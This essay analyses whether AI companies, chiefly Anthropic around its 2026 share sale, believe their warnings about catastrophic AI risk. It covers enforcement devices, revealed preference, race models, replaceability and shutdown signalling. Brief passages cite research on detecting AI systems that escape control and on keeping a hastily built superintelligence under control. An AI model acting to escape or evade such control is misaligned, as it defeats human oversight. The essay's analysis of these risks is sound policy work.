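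Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives outsiders little help. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to make directors balance profit against the company's public purpose, so someone who fears for his life but owns no shares can't bring a case. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, which was about 24,000 shares at the offering price. A worried investor could afford that, but judges give directors wide discretion over how to strike the balance.

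### Stronger ways to bind a company

To make its promise credible, a company could post a *forfeitable bond*, which is money held by a trustee that the company would lose if an independent arbitrator found a breach. Suppose Anthropic promised to delay a model for six weeks if it failed certain tests. The rough method used for the November delay puts the cost at no more than about $17 billion. At that cost, if a breach had a 50% chance of being caught and punished, the bond would have to exceed $34 billion to deter Anthropic from breaking its promise.

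Anthropic could afford a $34 billion bond. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion before the share sale, and the sale brought in another $79.4 billion, although the company needs much of this money for computing. If tying up $34 billion cost 5% a year in lost returns, a company that posted the bond would pay $1.7 billion a year, and one that planned to break its promise would probably lose the bond as well.

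Longer promises soon become too expensive to secure with a bond. Calculated the same way, a one-year delay could cost nearly $140 billion, so the bond would have to exceed $270 billion. A company that expected to earn trillions by being first to build superintelligence might break its promise and forfeit any bond it could afford.

Bonds would also worsen the pressure Karnofsky described, unless someone outside the company judged whether the trigger had been met. His broader objection to rigid promises is that AI changes quickly, so a company may be bound to do something that no longer makes anyone safer. An arbitrator could have the power to release the company from its promise, but then the company would have a reason to lobby the arbitrator.

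A *licence condition* needs no large deposit, because a company that broke the condition could lose the right to sell its model. Amodei's proposed agency would work roughly this way, and he compares it to the Federal Aviation Administration, which inspects aircraft designs before airlines can use them. The United States has no such licence for frontier models. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes the pre-release review that the president introduced in June 2026 as voluntary.

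The government could waive a licensing penalty, even though the company couldn't. An administration might ignore breaches because it wanted faster progress, or invent them because it had a grudge against the company. Anthropic has particular reason to worry about invented breaches, since a court has found that the government retaliated against it. Licensing can also shut out smaller competitors.

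A company could also sign a *contract that third parties can enforce*. It might promise a safety organisation that it won't train models beyond a certain level without an outside review, and name the public interest groups that may sue if it breaks the promise. American courts let outsiders enforce a contract if the parties intended to give them that right. But the signatories can often amend the contract before anyone relies on it, so it would need a clause that prevents this.

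Damages would also be hard to collect. Courts usually refuse to enforce agreed damages far larger than the harm, and a breach that hasn't yet hurt anyone may cause no measurable loss. The groups would therefore need a judge to order the company to stop training, and getting that order could take longer than the training itself. A contract between competitors would be easier to monitor, but it would bring back the risk of an antitrust suit.

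A company that feared less careful rivals would hesitate to use any of these devices to make an unconditional promise. It could still post a bond that it would lose only if its competitors verifiably slowed down and it did not. While verification remained unlikely, a company that did not believe its own warnings could post the same bond with little risk of losing it. As inspections became practical, that risk would become real for a company that had never meant to slow down.

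## Whether continued scaling shows that the companies do not believe their warnings

Bonds, licences and conditional promises matter only because the companies intend to keep building AI. Many critics take that intention as proof that the warnings are insincere. They argue that an engineer who thought an aircraft had a 10% chance of crashing wouldn't put her family on it, and likewise that nobody who thought a product had a 10% chance of killing everyone would build it. Because AI companies keep building, these critics conclude that their leaders don't believe the risk is that high.

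This is an argument from *revealed preference*, the method of inferring what people believe or want from what they choose to do. Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938 so that economists could study consumers without having to ask what they were thinking. It suits this dispute because building data centres costs far more than issuing warnings.

The argument that the companies do not believe their warnings is hard to dismiss. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, far more than any war has caused. The catastrophe would kill the executives and their children too. The executives are already rich, and nobody is forcing them to continue. If they continue anyway, the simplest explanation is that they think the risk is much smaller than they say.

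### How much they are building

*Scaling* means training and deploying ever more capable models with ever more computing power. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, had grown from about $895 billion to $900.9 billion by 10 November 2026. They included $70.7 billion due by the end of September 2027, and much of the rest ran to 2045. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would need more than 13 years to take in $900.9 billion in revenue.

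Some of this capacity will run existing models for customers, which adds little to the danger. But Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.9 billion of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and its own use of Claude rather than to serving customers.

Anthropic has also made it expensive to change course. According to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, the company's draft prospectus in September put its planned spending with six partners at $518 billion or more. About 80% of that, roughly $414 billion, was non-cancelable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. If Anthropic is still training large models in 2028, these contracts will be part of the reason, so its conduct then will be weaker evidence of what its leaders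 believe at the time.

Signing the contracts was more revealing, because a company that thought it might soon have to stop would want to be able to cancel. Such terms were available, since Anthropic can leave most of its agreement with xAI, worth up to $84.5 billion, at 90 days' notice. The suppliers may have refused to build so much capacity without a guaranteed buyer, and if Anthropic did stop, it could use the idle chips to serve existing models to customers. Still, a company that signs contracts without such terms probably doesn't expect to stop for long.

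The releases haven't slowed much either. Anthropic told investors that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models is "inherent to remaining at the frontier", according to Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. They add that the company released a new version of its Opus model 10 days after Amodei published his essay on pacing. The release is consistent with the essay, which asked for slower progress, not a halt. Anthropic must also have trained the model before he published the essay, but releases like this make people doubt him.

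### What the argument assumes about believers

The strength of continued scaling as evidence of disbelief depends on how often someone who believed the warnings would build anyway. Suppose an outsider starts out 50% sure that a company's leaders believe the risk is high, and that 98% of non-believers in their position would build. Under Bayes' rule, the outsider's updated estimate then varies widely with the assumed share of believers who would also build.

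| Chance that a believer would build | Probability of belief if the company builds | Probability of belief if it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 98% |
| 70% | 42% | 94% |
| 95% | 49% | 71% |

In the first row, 5 of 100 believers and 98 of 100 non-believers build, so only 5 of the 103 builders believe the warnings. Building would then be nearly conclusive evidence that a company doesn't believe its warnings. In the second row, 70 of 100 believers build, so building should hardly change the outsider's mind, no matter how many hundreds of billions the company spends.

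A person's choice depends on what he wants and what he thinks the alternatives are, as well as on how dangerous he thinks the thing is. Lighting a cigarette, for example, doesn't show that a smoker doubts the link with lung cancer. Critics who think that scaling proves disbelief are assuming something like the first row, which may seem obvious to them because they would not build AI if they thought it was this dangerous.

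### Reasons a believer might have to build

#### Someone else would do it

Suppose a company thinks there is a 22% chance that AI kills everyone if the company doesn't build it, because less careful developers would take its place, and a 20% chance if it does. Building then lowers the risk by 2 percentage points, which means 160 million fewer expected deaths. A company that puts the two risks at 2.2% and 2% also has a reason to build, although it thinks AI is about ten times safer. But a company that puts them at 20% and 21% has a reason not to build. The decision depends on the difference between the two risks, so an outsider who sees a company building AI learns almost nothing about how high the company thinks they are.

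This is the *replaceability* argument, and the companies use it openly. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended ending the company's pledge to pause by telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if "competitors are blazing ahead", as *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, also finds this argument in Amodei's essay of January 2026, which he reads as in effect committing Amodei to racing because others will go ahead regardless. Governments reason about each other in the same way. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

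Anthropic gives a related reason in its prospectus, where it contends that it has to make AI more powerful to make it safer. It also says that more powerful systems are more likely to behave in unexpected ways, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* calls this the central paradox. If safety researchers can learn what they need only from the most capable models, a company that wants to do the research has to build them.

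Even firms that agree about the danger can end up racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two rivals that can each race or go at a slower, safer pace. Racing makes a firm's profits grow faster but exposes both firms to the risk of a disaster. Suppose each firm's profits would grow 5 percentage points a year faster if both raced than if both held back, and 10 points faster if it raced alone.

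- If the effective risk from racing is below 5% a year, the firms can't sustain a joint slowdown.
- If it is between 5% and 10%, a slowdown can last only if each firm would notice quickly enough that the other had started to race.
- If it is 10% or more, a slowdown can last however long cheating takes to detect.

A firm that expects its rival to race gains nothing by holding back alone, so racing is a stable outcome at every level of risk. Two companies that both put the risk of catastrophe at 12% a year might therefore behave exactly like two that saw no danger.

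Greater fear can even make a race faster. Suppose a company thinks the risk is 20% if it builds the decisive system first and 30% if its rival does. A frightening accident then makes it double both figures. The gap grows from 10 points to 20, so the company has twice as much reason to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly finds that in races where the winner takes nearly everything, an accident short of extinction would not slow the players, and could speed them up, unless it led governments to change what the players stand to gain or lose.

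#### The benefits might be worth the risk

A person can also accept a large risk for a large enough reward. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, calculated how much risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. In his simplest model, AI raises each person's consumption by 10% a year (g), but every year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone (δ). Society should keep using AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches

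v = g / δ = 10

In the United States today, v is about 6, because people's choices imply that a year of life is worth roughly $250,000, and annual consumption is about $40,000 per person. v rises as people grow richer, because each additional dollar matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying.

How long they should go on depends on how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable to people, which economists measure with a coefficient called γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and v reaches 10 only after 40 years. By then, people are 55 times as rich and have run a total extinction risk of about one in three. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start, because g / δ is then 5 and v is already 6.

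Jones's second model is closer to the bet that AI executives describe. Society faces the risk of extinction once, at the start, and enjoys the benefits permanently if it survives. The table gives the largest risk worth taking.

| γ | Consumption grows 10% a year instead of 2% | The same growth, and the death rate halves | Unlimited consumption at once, death rate unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
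| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

The 4.9% figure comes from comparing two futures. With γ at 2, Jones's formula values the future without AI at 325 and the future with fast growth at 342. A gamble between 342 and nothing is better than a certain 325 only if the chance of survival is above 95.1%. Halving the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, raises the value of the successful future to 458, and a survival chance of 71% is then enough. Longer lives raise the value so much because, unlike greater wealth, they are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. Once γ is above 1, even unlimited consumption makes people only a little better off.

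The risk of more than 10% that Hubinger estimates is therefore too high to accept for growth alone, unless γ is close to 1. But it may be acceptable to someone who expects AI to cure most diseases, so such a person could believe the warnings and still build AI.

The model fits a company's decision imperfectly. Jones imagines a planner who weighs everyone's welfare and chooses between using AI and never using it. A company chooses only whether to join others in developing it, and the people it exposes to the risk haven't agreed to it. Jones also leaves out the option of waiting until research has made AI safer, which he says may be the best one. In his example, AI would halve the death rate, so about 0.5% of the population would die because of a year's delay. If the delay cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%, it would save twice as many people, leaving growth aside. Expected benefits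 can thus explain why a company that believes its warnings would build AI at all, but they don't explain well why it would build it as fast as possible.

#### It pays, and people believe what pays

An executive who cared only about himself could also believe his warnings and keep scaling up AI. Amodei's share sale in November implies that he owned nearly $19 billion of Anthropic stock. Suppose someone with that much to gain thinks his company adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance that everyone dies. Even if he values his own life at $10 billion, the added risk to himself costs him only $10 million, because nearly all of the expected harm falls on the other eight billion people.

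Nothing shows that Amodei reasons like this, and in his January essay he called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap", as Quartz noted. The calculation works only because the executive thinks his own company's contribution is small. If he thought the company added 10 points, the danger to himself would cost him $1 billion. Jones also finds that rich people should be less willing than poor people to gamble their lives for more consumption.

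Money can also change what someone believes. *Motivated reasoning* is the tendency to find the arguments for a convenient conclusion more persuasive than they are. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the same file on a real road accident and asked them to negotiate a settlement as plaintiff and defendant. Pairs who learned their sides before reading the file disagreed more about what a fair settlement would be, and more often failed to settle, than pairs who learned their sides afterwards.

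AI executives study the evidence about AI after taking a side, and they can deceive themselves more easily about whether their company reduces the risk than about how large the risk is. Researchers, colleagues and journalists argue constantly about the level of risk, which makes a comfortable figure hard to defend. It is much harder to check what would happen if one particular company had never existed. An executive who wants to build can keep his estimate of a 20% chance of catastrophe and persuade himself that it would be 22% without his company. He would then sincerely believe his warnings but be wrong that his company is helping.

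### Why the people in charge are the ones who chose to build

The people who run AI companies are not typical of those who believe AI could be catastrophic. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone, and that building it would make this more likely, doesn't start an AI company or soon leaves one. Hinton left Google to speak freely. Coxon joined Anthropic for its reputation on safety, according to The State of AI, and when he left he still called the work there sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. Semafor quotes his warning that the laboratories are "gambling with our lives". The executives who remain either reject these beliefs about AI's danger or put other things first.

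This selection weakens the claim that no believer would build. Believers who refused to build don't run AI companies, so critics who look only at the few people who do won't see them. The selection also affects how likely an outsider should initially think it is that a founder is a believer. If the people who wanted to found AI companies before there was money in it were mainly those who thought AI was momentous and dangerous, believers may have outnumbered non-believers among potential founders. Suppose there were 1,000 believers and 100 non-believers. Even if only 5% of the believers built, compared with 98% of the non-believers, there would be 50 believers and 98 non-believers among the founders, so about a third would be believers.

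Selection gives outsiders a reason to doubt the founders' judgement. Suppose that 100 careful people consider starting an AI company, and that one more company would raise the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point. Their estimates of its effect scatter around the truth. If 84 of them conclude that a new company would make matters worse and 16 that it would help, the 16 go ahead. They are all mistaken, even though they are honest and money has not affected their thinking. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this *the unilateralist's curse* in a 2016 article. When any one member of a group can act alone, the person who acts is usually the one who most overestimates the good it will do. So when a founder says that the world is safer with his company in it, outsiders should give his opinion less weight than that of an equally informed person who decided against founding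 one.

### Whether someone else really would build it

The replaceability argument is suspiciously convenient. A company can use it to call the profitable choice the responsible one, and it always applies, because there is always a competitor. It is also rarely tested. Nobody has seen what happens when a leading developer withdraws, and Anthropic has not published an estimate of the risk with and without Anthropic.

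Joining a race also speeds it up. OpenAI's founders wanted someone other than Google to get there first. Some of OpenAI's researchers then left to found a more careful company, Anthropic, and Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, later started another competitor. Each could plausibly say that others would build the technology anyway, and each made that more true for the next. Suppose the risk is 22%, and a careful new company lowers it by 2 points through its own conduct. If the extra competition also deprives the whole industry of a year of safety work, and that raises the risk by 3 points, the risk ends up at 23%. The company's founders will notice the 2 points more readily, because most of the harm happens at other companies.

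In a 2026 working paper, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn model companies racing towards AGI and find that competition may lead the companies to favour speed over safety, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

The national version of the argument has another weakness. When Bessent said that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead, he seemed to assume that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. If it did, its rivals would have every reason to stop it, by war if necessary. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) therefore argues that the assumptions that make a race attractive also make it self-defeating. A country that avoided such a war would still have to keep control of a system developed in haste and prevent whoever commanded it from taking power at home. The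 paper concludes that the United States would do better to cooperate with its rivals to avoid the race.

These replies show that the replaceability argument may be wrong, but executives could still believe it, and those who do can fear AI while building it. If the argument is as weak as the critics think, more executives must be fooling themselves or putting money first, but neither would show that they think the risk is low.

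### What would happen if a company shut down

Some people who fear AI have proposed that one of the leading companies, no matter which, close and explain that it doesn't want to be responsible for the technology that kills everyone. They argue that governments would then take the danger more seriously, and that other companies could no longer assume everyone will race. They expect this to work better than racing while doing some safety research, though not to solve the problem by itself.

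Stopping would be a very strong signal. In the table above, an outsider who thinks that 70% of believers would build should raise the probability of belief from 50% to 94% if a company stops. Anthropic was worth more than $1 trillion at its offering price, and it is hard to imagine a company giving that up over a danger it didn't believe in. A shutdown by a struggling company would be much less convincing. The public might conclude that it had run out of money and was using the danger as an excuse, and few people outside the industry would notice if a minor developer closed.

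The signal could also reverse the replaceability calculation. Suppose, as before, that the risk is 20% if the company builds and 22% if it quietly abstains. A dramatic shutdown might frighten governments into imposing controls that cut the risk to 2%. If the chance of that is 10%, the expected risk after a shutdown is

0.9 × 22% + 0.1 × 2% = 20%

which is the same as if the company had gone on building. A company that thinks the chance is higher than 10% should shut down, if it cares only about the risk. By continuing, its leaders reveal that they think such a shutdown would probably not change much, or that they have other aims. They know their own industry, so their pessimism may be justified. It is also exactly what motivated reasoning would produce.

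The usual objection to closing an AI company is that it could then do no more safety research. The proposal's supporters answer that the company could stop building more capable models and spend all its remaining money on safety and international coordination. Its researchers could study existing models or arrange access to other companies' latest ones.

Anthropic could probably afford to try this for a while. Its cash and the proceeds of the share sale total about $211 billion, almost three times the commitments due in the next year. It could also keep selling Claude. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic kept 66 cents of every dollar of revenue after paying for customers' computing, partners' fees and marketing. It would have more trouble later, because Wang and Soni report that new models drive its usage and revenue. Customers would gradually leave for better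 models, while the contracts would run for many more years.

The law is a smaller obstacle to ending the training of new models than people tend to assume. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors don't have to put profit first. According to Anthropic's prospectus, the founders hold 50.1% of the general vote and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of the board. If the founders and the trust agreed to stop training new models, outside shareholders would find it difficult to prevent them. Closing the company would be harder, because it would have to settle with its suppliers first.

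### When rivals don't believe the alarm

A company that found real evidence of danger might prefer to show it to its rivals rather than shut down, in the hope that everyone would slow down together. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, examines why this could fail. In the model, two competing laboratories each have a private system that warns of danger. Each laboratory decides whether to pay for a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence.

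Laboratories have reason to distrust a competitor's warning, because a laboratory that persuades its rival to slow down gains an advantage whether or not the danger is real. Suppose that real danger is present 10% of the time, that half of all laboratories warn only when it is, and that the other half always warn in order to slow their rivals. Out of 200 cases, a rival would hear 110 warnings, of which only 20 would be true, so it should put the probability of danger after a warning at about 18%. If it would pause only for a probability above 30%, it would carry on even when the warning came from an honest laboratory with excellent evidence.

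The paper describes a "hysteresis trap", in which laboratories stick to their course after the evidence has changed. Each sets the level of risk at which it would act too high because it fears losing its place in the race, so even compelling warnings don't lead to joint action. The paper also finds that laboratories that share only their most alarming evidence, perhaps hoping to strengthen the warning, can undermine trust in everything they share. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence for itself.

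*Signals in the Noise* (2026) draws on interviews with practitioners about using public information to detect AI systems that have escaped control. One interviewee thought that dramatic accounts of AI "going rogue" might have as much to do with business and investor relations as with what had happened. The interviewees consistently treated AI companies as interested parties and thought their safety disclosures needed checking against independent technical evidence.

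If outsiders with no stake in the race think this way, competitors surely do. When Amodei says that models are improving too quickly, Altman's colleagues at OpenAI have to consider that Anthropic may be ahead and want to stay there. If they keep scaling after hearing him, it may be because they distrust Anthropic rather than because they think AI is safe. Because companies have issued warnings for so long without giving anything up, a company with frightening test results is less likely to be believed, and one that expects not to be believed has more reason to keep building. Evaluators who work inside several companies could help, since a rival might believe METR even if it wouldn't believe Amodei.

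### What scaling does reveal

If a company keeps scaling, its leaders probably either think their own participation does little harm or value something else more than avoiding that harm. Either could be true of an executive who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% or of one who puts it at 0.2%. Continued scaling is therefore much better evidence of the leaders' priorities, and of how they view their company's effect on the risk, than of how much danger they see.

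Better evidence would come from situations in which the usual excuses for scaling don't apply, and the most useful of these would be a clear lead. A company whose nearest competitor is a year behind can stop for six months without being overtaken. Leaders who are building only because others would could be expected to use that time to make their models safer, while those who want market share or don't believe in the danger would use it to get further ahead. Anthropic may have had a lead in April 2026, when it kept Mythos Preview from most customers. It gave up sales, but it was soon training the models that followed. That is some evidence that it worried more about hackers than about the pace of development, although outsiders couldn't tell how far ahead it was, and OpenAI released a stronger model within months.

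Outsiders would also learn something from a company that slows down while it is *behind*, because it can't be relying on the replaceability argument, at least not consistently. Anthropic's six-week delay in November is a small example.

Outsiders could also learn from what a company wrote before it decided to build. If its leaders build because they think doing so lowers the risk of catastrophe from 22% to 20%, someone should have tried to estimate both figures, and the estimates should change when a competitor becomes more careful or a new one appears. METR's staff inside Anthropic could look for documents with these estimates. If they found only an estimate of the danger, and nothing about Anthropic's own effect on it, that would suggest the company came up with the argument after it had decided to build.

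The next contracts for computing power may be easier to check, since listed companies have to disclose the important ones. A developer that thinks it may have to stop should be willing to pay for the right to cancel. If cancellation terms added 5% to the price of a $100 billion agreement, they would cost $5 billion. A company that saw a 10% chance of having to abandon the agreement halfway through would expect the terms to save it about $5 billion, which is 10% of the remaining $50 billion. A company that never meant to stop would decline the terms.
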